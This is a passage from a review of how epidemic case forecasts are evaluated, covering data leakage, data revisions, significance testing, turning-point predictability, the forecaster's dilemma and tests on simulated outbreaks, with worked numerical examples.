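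Short windows have a drawback too, because estimates from few observations are noisy. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, most practitioners prefer the growing window, especially for short series. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, chose a fixed window of 21 days for US case forecasts because the relationships in the data might change over time. To make up for the short window, they pooled data from 306 hospital regions, which gave them 6,426 training examples for each fit.

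### How the ranking changes with the weeks

For the twelve-week series, the first one-step-ahead forecast can be made at the end of week 2, because growth extrapolation needs two counts.

| Week | Count | Persistence | Error | Growth extrapolation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 225 | 150 | 75 | 225.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 340 | 225 | 115 | 337.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 500 | 340 | 160 | 513.8 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 600 | 500 | 100 | 735.3 | 135.3 |
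| 7 | 580 | 600 | 20 | 720.0 | 140.0 |
| 8 | 450 | 580 | 130 | 560.7 | 110.7 |
| 9 | 320 | 450 | 130 | 349.1 | 29.1 |
| 10 | 230 | 320 | 90 | 227.6 | 2.4 |
| 11 | 200 | 230 | 30 | 165.3 | 34.7 |
| 12 | 190 | 200 | 10 | 173.9 | 16.1 |

The mean absolute errors depend on which of these rows the researcher holds out.

| Weeks scored | Persistence | Growth extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5, the rise | 116.7 | 5.4 |
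| 6 to 8, around the peak | 83.3 | 128.7 |
| 11 and 12, the tail | 20.0 | 25.4 |
| 3 to 12, all weeks | 86.0 | 48.5 |

Even when the arithmetic is correct, the result depends on which weeks are tested. A researcher who holds out the last two weeks, as is conventional, finds persistence slightly more accurate than growth extrapolation. Someone writing in week 5 would find that growth extrapolation cuts the error by 95%, and someone who tested only weeks 6 to 8 would find that it raises the error by more than half.

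Scoring all ten weeks is the fairest of the four choices, and it favours growth extrapolation. But the average depends on how long this wave spent rising, turning and falling. A wave with a long plateau would have more weeks like week 7, when persistence missed by 20 and growth extrapolation by 140. We can't tell from one wave which method will do better in the next unless the two have similar shapes.

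In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 standard datasets, none chosen to represent an epidemic, and counted how many methods could be made to look best by selecting which datasets to report. With four datasets, a typical number in published papers, 46% of the methods could come first and 77% could reach the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. Choosing which weeks to hold out gives a researcher the same freedom, and it is harder for readers to notice because the paper still uses a single, familiar series.

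### Separate weeks for tuning

Many methods have a setting that someone has to choose, such as the share of recent growth to carry forward. If the researcher chooses it by looking at the held-out weeks, those weeks no longer give a fair test of the method. Suppose the options are to carry forward none of the growth, half of it (on the logarithmic scale) or all of it. For weeks 6 to 8, the mean errors are 83.3, 68.0 and 128.7. A paper that tried all three and reported 68.0 as the accuracy of "damped growth" would have chosen the setting using outcomes that no forecaster could have known at the time.

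The usual remedy is to split the data into training weeks for fitting, validation weeks for choosing settings and test weeks for the final score. If weeks 3 to 5 are the validation weeks, the three settings have errors of 116.7, 62.6 and 5.4. The researcher therefore carries all of the growth forward, and the test error for weeks 6 to 8 is 128.7, almost twice the 68.0 that came from choosing the setting on the test weeks.

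In a rolling test, the validation weeks can move along with the origin. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes Google's ERA, a system in which a language model writes and improves forecasting software. ERA chose its model for each period by performance over the preceding six weeks. Validation weeks often come from a different part of the wave than the test weeks, as they do in the example, so the setting that does best in validation can do worst in the test. Anyone forecasting in real time has the same problem, so this isn't a flaw in the test.

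### Why randomly chosen weeks leak

Outside forecasting, the standard way to test a machine learning model is k-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles the observations, divides them into, say, five groups, and holds out each group in turn while training on the other four. With a time series, this usually leaves the weeks just before and just after a held-out week in the training data.

If week 6 is held out but the method may use weeks 5 and 7, it can guess the midpoint of their counts, 500 and 580. That guess, 540, misses the true count of 600 by 60, while real forecasts for that week missed by 100 (persistence) and 135 (growth extrapolation). Over weeks 3 to 11, the midpoint method has a mean error of 27.5, compared with 52.1 for growth extrapolation and 94.4 for persistence. But nobody can forecast this way, because it requires the following week's count.

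A model can benefit from data on later weeks without explicitly interpolating. An autoregression, for example, is trained to predict each week's count from the counts before it. If week 7 is held out and week 8 is in the training data, week 7's count is an input in a training example. The fitted weights also reflect the downturn after week 7, which a forecaster at the end of week 6 had not seen.

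Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured a related leak using 1,462 days of temperature records and an LSTM, a type of neural network. In the leaky version, they built the overlapping input sequences before dividing the data, so sequences on both sides of a boundary shared values. In the clean version, they divided the data first. With ten-fold cross-validation, the leak made the error look up to 20.5% lower, even though the folds were unshuffled blocks of consecutive days. With one or two splits in time order, the effect was usually below 5%. Temperature has a strong yearly cycle, so the percentages may not carry over to epidemics, but epidemic data can leak in the same way.

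Comparing a random split with a test in time order can also overstate the effect of leakage. The early steps of a growing-window test have little training data, which causes part of any extra error. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) separates the effect of training size from that of leakage by adding a third test, with rows in random order but the same number of training rows as the test in time order.

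*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* supports random folds only for a purely autoregressive model whose errors are uncorrelated, fitted to a series whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. The review recommends them for short series, where holding out the end wastes scarce data. Epidemic series are often short, but their behaviour changes within weeks, and the review favours testing in time order for series that change. Time order is safer for case counts because its main drawback is a noisier estimate of the error, while random folds can make the estimate too low.

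Information from later weeks can also leak into the inputs before the data are split. If a researcher smooths the twelve counts with a centred three-week average, the value for week 5 becomes 480, which is partly based on week 6. Dividing every count by the series maximum makes the inputs for week 3 depend on the height of the peak. When one model learns from many regions, data from a region whose wave came early can reveal what happened later elsewhere unless the training data for every region stop on the same date. Readers of a paper can rarely check any of this without the code. In a rolling test, held-out weeks are supposed to join the training set as the forecast origin moves forward, so an error of one week is easy to make and hard to notice.

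### Data vintages

A retrospective test that uses only data for earlier weeks can still include information from the future, because health authorities revise past counts. A data vintage is the data as they stood on a given date. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a repository that records both when the events behind each value took place and when the value was issued. Researchers can therefore retrieve the whole series as it looked on, for example, 28 September 2020. The US hub also kept old versions of the case data.

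McDonald and colleagues give an example from the hospital region around Charlotte, North Carolina. The data showed a spike in its case rate in October 2020, until a correction on 19 October brought the spike down and changed all the earlier values. Anyone forecasting the day before the correction had to use the data with the spike, but a retrospective test on today's data uses the corrected values.

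Revisions affect some methods more than others. Suppose the count for week 4 in the example was first published as 280 and only later became 340. In real time, persistence would have forecast 280 for week 5, missing the 500 cases by 220 instead of 160. Growth extrapolation would have forecast 348 and missed by 152 instead of 14. Testing on the final data makes both methods look more accurate than they were, but the effect is far larger for growth extrapolation because it uses the latest count twice.

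McDonald and colleagues ran their US case forecasts for June to December 2020 twice, once with the final data and once with the data available at the time. The weighted interval score looked up to 10% better with the final data, and the order of the models changed. Two of the models added medical insurance claims, each from a different provider, to the same autoregression. They did about equally well on the final data. On the data available at the time, one of them lost its advantage over the plain autoregression, because insurers' late claims had changed the recent values in its claims data the most.

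The best-documented case of a retrospective forecast looking better than it should concerns hospital admissions. ERA's retrospective forecasts for the 2024/25 season had a mean WIS of 25.9 for 52 US states and territories, compared with 29.1 for the CDC's ensemble, an 11% improvement. But ERA used the final data, while the ensemble had only the data available at the time. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the forecasts by how much the last available data point was later revised.

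| Later revision of the last data point | ERA's WIS relative to the CDC ensemble |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |
| All forecasts | 0.89 |

The two performed equally well where revisions had barely changed the data, but ERA appeared 31% better where revisions had changed them by more than a quarter. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for a fifth of the total difference. Forecasts dated 28 December 2024, when holidays disrupt reporting, accounted for 28% of it.

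Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains almost all of the gain. Grouping the forecasts is a less direct test than rerunning ERA on the old vintages, and the middle rows could hide a small real advantage. But the tie in the first row is hard to reconcile with a general improvement of 11%. They also point out that matching the CDC ensemble is impressive in itself, and that a revised version of the system later did well in real time.

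*Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* reports that the first published US influenza values are generally too low early in the season and too high towards its end. A forecaster who treats these values as final will tend to expect a lower, later peak and then a longer epidemic. Some forecasters therefore also model how the values will be revised, but a test on final data doesn't measure how much this helps.

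Even with the right vintage at each origin, a model is fitted to older weeks that have already been through most of their revisions, but forecasts from recent weeks that have not. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes an alternative from economics, where modellers fit to past values as they stood when they were new.

Final data can be a reasonable choice for a different question. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* used them on purpose to estimate how much case counts could help hospital forecasts if the data were complete immediately. The result is an upper limit on the help a forecaster could expect in practice. The evaluator also has to choose which version of the outcome to score against, and there is no agreed rule for choosing. The European hub's organisers accept scoring against later, corrected counts as valid, but say it is unclear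 whether forecasters should have to predict the corrections.

### How many independent tests one wave contains

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) scored about 9.7 million forecasts. Most were for more than 3,000 counties over the same 73 weeks, which included four main rises in cases: late summer 2020, the following winter, Delta and the start of Omicron. The effective sample for judging how a method handles the start of a wave is therefore closer to four than to millions.

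Cases rise and fall at similar times in regions that share a wave, so a method that misses the turn in one state probably misses it in neighbouring states too. Lopez and colleagues checked this with Moran's I, which measures whether neighbouring places have similar values and is near 0 when there is no spatial pattern. Across states, Moran's I for the hub ensemble's relative WIS was 0.36, too high to be explained by chance.

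The Diebold-Mariano test can allow for correlation between weeks. It starts from the difference between the two methods' scores in each week and divides the mean difference, d, by its standard error:

DM = d / √(V / n), with V = γ₀ + 2 × (w₁γ₁ + w₂γ₂ + …)

n is the number of weeks and γ₀ is the variance of the weekly differences. γ₁ is the covariance between differences one week apart, γ₂ is the covariance between differences two weeks apart, and so on. The weights w usually shrink as the gap between weeks grows. If the weekly differences were independent, V would equal γ₀. Positive correlation makes V larger, which weakens the evidence. Values of DM beyond about ±2 are significant at the conventional 5% level.

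In the twelve-week example, growth extrapolation's error is on average 37.5 cases (44%) lower than persistence's over ten weeks. The Diebold-Mariano (DM) statistic divides this mean difference by its standard error. The variance of the weekly differences is about 5,949, so if the weeks were independent, the standard error would be 24.4 and DM would be −1.54. But differences in neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.32. The Newey-West method with one lag counts their covariance with a weight of one half, which raises the standard error to 28.0 and gives a DM of −1.34. The improvement could therefore be due to chance.

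The errors of an ideal forecast k steps ahead are correlated over at most k − 1 steps (*Forecaster's Dilemma*, 2015), so ideal one-week-ahead forecasts would have uncorrelated errors. Real one-week-ahead forecasts often have correlated errors, and *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) warns that naive benchmarks in particular tend to have highly dependent errors. Persistence, for example, was too low in every week from 3 to 6 and too high in every week from 7 to 12.

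If the same wave hits 50 regions in exactly the same way, 49 of them add no information. A researcher who treats the 500 differences as independent would get a standard error of about 3.4 and a DM of −10.9, and would wrongly appear to have overwhelming evidence. Real regions are not identical, but even moderate correlation between them makes the effective sample much smaller than it appears. If every pair among n regions has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent regions. For 50 regions, that is about 8 if the correlation is 0.1 and about 2 if it is 0.5.

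A simple remedy is to average the score difference across regions for each week, then run the test on the weekly averages. In the 50-region example, this gives −1.34 again. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) averages across US cities in the same way, because one weather system can affect New York and Philadelphia on the same day. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, developed tests that keep the units separate and allow for dependence between them. These tests worked well in simulations, and the economists applied them to growth and inflation forecasts for many countries.

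A short record limits what any statistical test can show. *ForeComp* (2026) reproduces an earlier finding that the standard Diebold-Mariano test can give spuriously significant results in small samples, and provides a version with stricter critical values. According to *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024), the test is also less likely to detect a difference between two methods that differ only during a brief period of upheaval, even if the difference is enormous then. The start of a wave is such a period. Many epidemic studies skip formal tests and compare average scores. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) accepts this as a practical guide if the forecasts were truly prospective and the researchers reported every comparison they made.

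### Missing forecasts and anomalous weeks

Teams choose when to submit, so they partly choose which weeks they are tested on. A team that used growth extrapolation in the example and stopped after week 5 would have a mean error of 5.4, about a twentieth of the persistence error for the same weeks. Pairwise comparison would not correct for the early stop.

In the US hub, the model LNQ-ens1 beat all others on most measures of case forecasts, but it covered only about two-thirds of the evaluation period and stopped in June 2021, before the Delta wave. It still met the rules set by Lopez and colleagues, which required forecasts in at least half of the weeks, with all seven quantiles and all four horizons, and for at least 50 states and territories in the state-level comparison. Those rules kept 64.8% of the submitted forecasts in the analysis. Stricter rules would have made the comparison more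 even but removed more teams.

Another option is to score only the period that every model covers. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* did this for death forecasts, starting on 14 December 2020, when the last model became available. As a check, it also rescored the case forecasts over this shorter period, and the results were broadly the same.

Evaluators also remove weeks when the reported count is clearly a reporting artefact. If a health authority added a backlog of 300 old cases to week 9 of the example, the count would be 620 instead of 320. Persistence would be off by 170 that week and by 390 the next. Growth extrapolation would forecast 854 for week 10 and 85 for week 11, when the actual counts were 230 and 200. Corrections can also produce negative weekly counts, because the hubs calculate new cases by subtracting one cumulative total from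 the next.

*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* excluded forecasts made in the week of any data point that a later release changed by more than 5%, and in the week after. This removes the worst of the errors in persistence forecasts, but growth extrapolation is affected for a further week. When Bosse and colleagues rescored European forecasts, they removed the points that the hub had marked as anomalies and any remaining negative counts. For cases, they removed an average of 12.1 of 92 weeks per country, or about 13%.

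Removing so many weeks could change a ranking, especially if the rule depends on the shape of the curve. A rule that drops weeks with unexpectedly high counts may remove a reporting backlog, or it may remove the first week of a real surge, which is the week that matters most. A rule that drops weeks whose counts were later revised avoids this, though revisions may be more common when cases surge and laboratories fall behind. Lopez and colleagues tested both kinds of rule, and neither substantially changed their results. One excluded weeks with revised counts. The other excluded weeks in which at least two of three algorithms flagged a daily count as an outlier, along with the week after each. Those outliers affected 686 of 27,489 combinations of week and place.

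### Registering forecasts and analyses in advance

Pre-registration means publishing a study's plan before its results can influence it. For a forecasting study, the plan would name the origins and horizons, the data source and version, the score, the baseline, the main method, and the rules for missing and anomalous weeks. Readers could then see if a researcher who had registered weeks 3 to 12 reported only weeks 11 and 12.

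A hub archive helps readers check which forecasts teams submitted. Cramer and colleagues describe the US hub as a public, independent registration system for forecasts. When a team corrected a software error, the archive kept both the old and the new file. From February 2021 the hub also marked the exact version of its files used in each week's ensemble, so anyone can trace which forecasts went into it.

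Archiving forecasts as they are submitted registers the forecasts but not the analysis. An evaluator who opens the archive two years later already knows the outcomes and can still choose the period, the minimum number of submissions and the scale. For this reason, the organisers of the German and Polish hub also registered their evaluation plan. Registering a forecast also does not fix the method used to produce it. The team behind LNQ-ens1 chose the weights of its three component models by hand each week, and the European hub did not record whether teams changed their methods.

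Bracher and Funk argue that new methods are best compared with hub forecasts by submitting to the hub in real time, and that any retrospective comparison has to carefully reconstruct the data available at the time. Submitting in real time rules out leakage from later revisions and from knowledge of the outcome, but it is slow. A team that starts in October will have forecast only one winter wave by spring, and the relative performance of methods can change markedly from one season to the next.

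## Why peaks and sudden changes are hard to forecast: theory and simulated outbreaks

Even with the right data and a fair test, a forecaster has to estimate how fast cases are growing, and an error in that estimate has a larger effect on the forecast with each week of the horizon. Suppose a region has 800 cases and the number will grow by 25% a week, a growth factor of 1.25, but the forecaster uses 1.375, which is 10% too high.

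| Weeks ahead | Actual cases | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 10% |
| 2 | 1,250 | 1,513 | 21% |
| 3 | 1,563 | 2,080 | 33% |
| 4 | 1,953 | 2,860 | 46% |

The errors multiply, so a weekly growth factor that is 10% too high makes the forecast 46% too high after four weeks (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). One that is 10% too low makes it 34% too low.

Ordinary reporting noise can cause a mistake of this size. If the latest weekly count is 5% too high and the one before it is 5% too low, their ratio is 10.5% too high.

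Real changes in growth cause larger errors than noise does. If growth of 25% a week gives way to a fall of 20%, a forecaster who still expects 25% growth overshoots by 56% in a single week. This is why growth extrapolation was less accurate than persistence around the peak of the twelve-week example. To avoid the error, the forecaster would have to know in advance when growth will stop.

### What the SIR model needs to know about a peak

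The SIR model's rate of change in the number of infected people, βIS/N − γI, can be rewritten as

γI × (R₀ × S/N − 1)

where R₀ = β/γ is the basic reproduction number, meaning the reproduction number when everyone is susceptible. The expression is zero when S/N = 1/R₀. The number of infected people therefore peaks when the susceptible share has fallen to one half if R₀ is 2, and to one third if R₀ is 3. New infections peak slightly earlier, when the susceptible share still exceeds 1/R₀ by the share of people currently infected.

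Early in an outbreak almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate γ(R₀ − 1). Forecasters can estimate this product from early case counts, but not γ and R₀ separately. Growth of 25% a week is a rate of 0.032 a day. If people are infectious for 5 days on average, that rate implies an R₀ of 1.16, and the epidemic peaks when 86% are still susceptible. If they are infectious for 10 days, R₀ is 1.32 and the peak comes at 76%. In a city of one million with no prior immunity, two epidemics with the same early curve could therefore peak after about 138,000 infections or about 242,000.

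The forecaster also sees only reported cases, not all infections. If 22% of infections are reported, the two epidemics would peak after about 30,000 and 53,000 cumulative cases. If 35% are reported, the figures are 48,000 and 85,000. Immunity from earlier waves or vaccination adds another unknown.

Even case counts from a finished wave do not determine R₀ or the average infectious period in an SIR model. Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2024), in *Ambiguity in the use of SIR models to fit epidemic incidence data*, fitted SIR curves to New York City's daily Omicron cases from 28 November 2021 to 20 February 2022. One curve assumed an average infectious period of 2.9 days and the other 25.6 days, and the two were almost identical. They also proved that for every R₀ above 1, some SIR curve matches a wave's total cases, average date and spread over time. The model's other three parameters only stretch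 the curve in time, scale its height or shift its date, so they can compensate for a wrong R₀. The best fit had the 25.6-day period, far longer than they expected, and they drew no medical conclusion from it.

This ambiguity harms a forecast only if the candidate curves diverge after the forecast is made. They do before the peak, because each R₀ implies a different turning point. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) found that the height and date of the peak and the initial growth rate are easier to estimate than the model's separate parameters. Even so, the data did not make the true values of these easier quantities 20 times more probable, on average, until the outbreak peaked. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2021) also concluded that inferring the parameters from noisy data well before the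 peak is problematic.

### Can anyone forecast a turning point?

The best-known argument that turning points cannot be forecast precisely is *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020), which adds confinement to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, so the reproduction number eventually falls to R₀ × p/(p + q). If that value is below 1, cases peak and decline. If it is above 1, growth slows for a while and then continues exponentially at a lower rate. Growth slows in both cases, so a slowdown does not show that a peak is coming.

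Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spain's active cases, meaning diagnosed people who had not yet recovered or died, from 1 to 29 March 2020. Schools had closed on 11 March and a strict lockdown began on 14 March. Only 26% of the fitted parameter sets led to a peak, while the other 74% led to slower growth. Active cases actually peaked around 18 April.

To test whether better data would help, the preprint *Predictability* (2020) generated an error-free epidemic from the same model and fitted its growth phase. The possible futures still diverged quickly, and adding more days of data did not always narrow their range. Its abstract concludes that the turning point cannot be precisely forecast.

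Spain is a weak test of that answer. The government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, one day after the data ended, so the model was fitted to weaker measures than those in force when cases peaked. Also, a single outcome cannot show whether the stated 26% probability of that peak was right.

The error-free experiment is better evidence, but it supports a narrower claim. In that simulated epidemic, confinement was too weak to produce a peak. The fit correctly put the probability of no peak at 97%, but was uncertain about the epidemic's size. The chosen parameters also imply an R₀ of about 20, partly because cases stayed active for an average of 48 days. Castro and colleagues call such fitted values "effective", meaning that they reproduce the curve but need not match biology. Fixing some values from independent studies would rule out some possible futures, although Castro and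 colleagues argue that the remaining parameters can often still fit almost anything.

Studies of other outbreaks mostly reached similar conclusions about timing. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted growth curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto and could detect its three turning points only 10, 5 and 7 days after they happened. With data up to 25 May, a day after the last turning point, the model estimated the final size of the second phase at 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. The estimate rose to 271 four days later and settled at about 249 in June, just outside the first range. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size settled only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. Mosquito numbers fall sharply from May each year, so the paper suggested that a forecaster could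 assume the turning point would come before then, whatever the case counts showed.

Some forecasts appear to have succeeded. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports a forecast, finished on 10 April 2022, that daily infections would reach a turning point on 13 April and that the total would pass 300,000 on 14 April. Both happened on those dates. But the modellers finished the forecast only three days before the turning point, during a lockdown already in force, and submitted it to a preprint server one day before. It is also a single success, and modellers have less reason to publish forecasts that miss a peak.

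The US Omicron wave is a stronger counterexample. White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, note that the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub's first Omicron projections were accurate about the wave's timing and size. White and León suggest that the variant, which could evade immunity, spread much as a simple SIR model would predict. Because scenario projections depend on assumed conditions, these do not show that a forecaster could have predicted the timing without those assumptions.

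The evidence supports Castro and colleagues' claim that exact dates, such as that of a peak, cannot be forecast several weeks ahead, especially when a change in behaviour or policy ends the wave. It does not show that next week's count is unpredictable, and they accept that forecasts can be reliable over a short period.

### Changes that come from outside the model

A model fitted to past counts assumes that the conditions behind them will continue. *Long-term forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic*, a commentary that calls such forecasts a dangerous idea, lists conditions that modellers rarely know well: how many cases go unreported, how many people comply with distancing and masks, how available and accurate tests are, and how much immunity exists.

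A new variant can spread unnoticed while total cases fall. Suppose that 760 of this week's 800 cases come from an old variant that shrinks by 10% a week, and 40 come from a new one that doubles every week. The last three weekly totals were 948, 864 and 800, and the next four will be 764, 776, 874 and 1,139. Extrapolating the latest weekly change in the total would give a forecast of 587 for the fourth week, about half the actual number. A forecaster with genetic sequencing data could forecast the rise by treating the variants separately, but would need to estimate the new variant's doubling time from a few early cases.

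A forecaster may know when a restriction will start but not how large its effect will be. If there are 800 cases when a lockdown takes effect, and it could change the weekly growth factor to anything from 0.7 to 1.1, the forecast for four weeks later ranges from 192 to 1,171 cases. People also change their behaviour without being ordered to, and a frightening forecast may be one reason.

If laboratories reach their testing capacity while infections are still rising, reported cases level off, which looks like a peak. A forecaster could not anticipate this from past counts alone, but might notice it if they also had the number of tests and the share that were positive.

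### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters by surge weeks alone rewards the wrong ones, even though most of the interest is in surges. *Forecaster's Dilemma* gives this problem its name. If only extreme outcomes count, always predicting a calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy.

Suppose ten regions each report 800 cases. The next week, nine report 800 again and one reports 1,600, and nothing in the data shows in advance which region will double. One forecaster honestly gives every region a 90% probability of 800 and a 10% probability of 1,600, so the median forecast is 800. A second always predicts 1,600, and a third always predicts 800 with certainty.

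| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all ten regions | Error in the surge region only | Threshold-weighted score, all ten regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80 | 800 | 36 |
| Always 1,600 | 720 | 0 | 360 |
| Always 800 | 80 | 800 | 40 |

The forecaster who always predicts a surge does nine times worse than the honest one over all ten regions, but is perfect in the surge region alone.

The same thing happens with less extreme forecasts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* simulated 10,000 outcomes in which only a third of the variance was predictable. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to it. Over all outcomes, the mean absolute error was 0.64 for the perfect forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35. Extreme outcomes in this simulation come mostly from the unpredictable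 part, so when the outcome was 2, the perfect forecast averaged only 0.67. The extremist's forecast averaged 3.17, which was slightly closer. The effect disappears when most of the variation is predictable, which is not the case for epidemic surges.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) illustrates the incentive to exaggerate with a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If managers check forecasts only after days like this, a forecaster is not penalized for exaggerating demand on other days.

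One remedy is a proper score that gives more weight to high counts but still includes every week, such as the threshold-weighted score in the table. For each number of cases above a chosen threshold, here 1,200, it takes the forecast probability that the count will be no higher than that number. It then subtracts 1 if that turned out to be true and 0 if not, squares the result, and adds up the squares. The honest forecaster's probability is 0.9 for every number from 1,200 to 1,600. In a quiet region the squared difference is 0.01, which adds up to 4 over 400 numbers. In the surge region it is 0.81, which adds up to 324. The average over ten regions is 36. Unlike the absolute error, this score also separates the honest forecaster from the one who always said 800, because only the honest forecaster gave the surge any probability.

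In the simulation from *Forecaster's Dilemma*, a weighted score of this kind put the perfect forecaster (0.018) back ahead of the extremist (0.575). But in the paper's first experiments, statistical tests that used weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the superior forecast than tests that used ordinary ones, partly because the weights discard information about the rest of the distribution.

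An evaluator can also group weeks by something known on the forecast date, such as the latest growth rate or the forecast itself. Every false alarm then counts against a forecaster who predicts surges everywhere. Grouping by what happened afterwards is riskier, because even a well-calibrated forecaster will tend to look too low in weeks later labeled as increasing and too high in weeks when cases turn down. Accuracy by epidemic phase is still worth reporting beside the full score, because it shows where the large errors occur, but it should not decide the ranking by itself.

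### Are some seasons inherently harder to forecast?

White and León, of the California Department of Public Health, asked whether some of the error comes from the data rather than the models. They used a measure called forecastability, which is based on how evenly a series' variation is spread across cycles of different lengths. Random noise, whose variation is spread evenly across all cycles, scores 0%, and a perfect sine wave, which has only one cycle, scores 100%. Stock market returns score about 1%, and monthly temperatures can score above 50%.

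A forecastability score for California's influenza hospital admissions, calculated for each season from 2000 to 2022, ranged statewide from 19.5% in 2021–22 to 41.6% in 2017–18. Seasons with higher peaks were generally more forecastable, and peak height explained 81% of the variation in the score between seasons. Seasons disrupted by the 2009 influenza pandemic scored lower than their size would suggest.

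They then compared the score with the accuracy of archived forecasts of COVID-19 and influenza admissions in US states in the 2022–23 and 2023–24 seasons. For COVID-19 in 2022–23, forecastability ranged from 10% in Idaho to 30% for the whole country, and the hub ensemble's relative error, measured by WIS on the log scale, fell from about 26% to 14% over that range. The ensemble's error was not significantly related to the score for influenza in 2022–23, the only such exception. Its advantage over the persistence baseline grew with forecastability for both diseases in both seasons. Forecastability differed more between seasons and places than between the two diseases.

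White and León attribute the ensemble's growing advantage to better ensemble forecasts, arguing that the baseline changed little. Their results only partly support this, because the baseline's absolute error also fell significantly as forecastability rose in three of the four combinations of disease and season.

The measure is also hard to separate from population size. Large places have smoother counts, which are easier to forecast and score higher, and adding up daily data over longer periods also raised the score. With weekly instead of daily data, the link between population and forecastability was significant in only one of four cases. Forecasters cannot use a season's score as it stands, because it is unknown until the season ends. Sharp peaks also raise the score, even though forecasts usually do worst near them. Evaluators could still use the measure to compare methods tested in different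 seasons, because a low average error may partly reflect an easy season.

### Testing methods on simulated outbreaks

Real waves are few and often hit many places at once. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) therefore simulated their own outbreaks with Covasim, a program that models individual people infecting one another, in a population of one million. They tried three values for each of four properties of the disease, such as the probability that a case becomes severe. Combining these with four patterns of mobility, including one with sudden lockdowns, gave 324 outbreaks of 300 days each.

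They tested 14 models by forecasting the number of people in hospital 7 and 14 days ahead, once every 20 days. They dropped dates with fewer than 10 people in hospital, which would otherwise have made up 44% of the data and favoured models that do well when there is little epidemic activity. That left 2,549 forecast dates. For each date they ranked the models and scaled the ranks from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst.

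A vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts hospital numbers, infections and mobility from one another, had the best average rank on the WIS, at 0.26 for 7 days and 0.29 for 14 days. Every model was the best on some dates and the worst on others. The VAR ranked much better when the reproduction number was between 1.2 and 3 (0.13) than when it was between 0.5 and 0.8 (0.44). This comparison avoids the forecaster's dilemma because the researchers grouped the dates by the reproduction number on the day of the forecast, not by what happened next.

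Average percentage errors, after leaving out each model's worst 5%, show how quickly accuracy fell with the horizon.

| Model | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 7 days (baseline) | 55% | 100% |
| Exponential growth curve | 17% | 39% |
| VAR | 31% | 110% |
| Compartmental model with mobility data | 21% | 41% |

Compartmental models ranked better at the longer horizon, and autoregressive models ranked worse. A compartmental model given the true recovery rates ranked only marginally better on the WIS than one that estimated them from the data, and worse on the error of the central forecast. This is consistent with the earlier result that very different parameters can produce similar curves. The simulated data favoured the VAR, which received infection and mobility data without noise or delay. It did worse when the researchers delayed the data or added noise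 to the infection counts.

The rankings from simulated outbreaks held only partly for real epidemics. Béchade and colleagues ran the same models on COVID-19 hospital data from 2020 for Sweden, France, Belgium, the Czech Republic and the United States. The VAR's average rank for 7-day forecasts worsened from 0.26 to 0.44, although the real-data ranking also included six ensembles. At 14 days, only one of the other 13 individual models had a lower percentage error than the baseline. The median ensemble's error was 14% at 7 days and 27% at 14 days, compared with 26% and 38% for the baseline. An ensemble that changed its weights with the reproduction number had been the best on simulated data, but on real data it did worse than the median ensemble on most measures.

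The simulations also suggested that disagreement between models could help identify unreliable forecasts in advance. The median ensemble's error a week later was small when the 14 models agreed, but ranged from small to very large when they disagreed. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.51, against a theoretical maximum of about 0.6.

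## Comparisons of methods on past data

Many retrospective studies fit several methods to the same series and score them on the same held-out weeks, so no method scores better because its forecasts for difficult weeks are missing. The results still depend on which series, weeks and methods the researchers chose.

### Small comparisons from the COVID-19 years

Dozens of papers compared a few methods on case counts from one or a few countries. They often included ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), which predicts changes in a series from earlier changes and corrects for its own recent errors. Three numbers describe each version. For example, ARIMA(7,1,0) predicts each day's change from the changes on the previous seven days, differences the series once and uses no error corrections.

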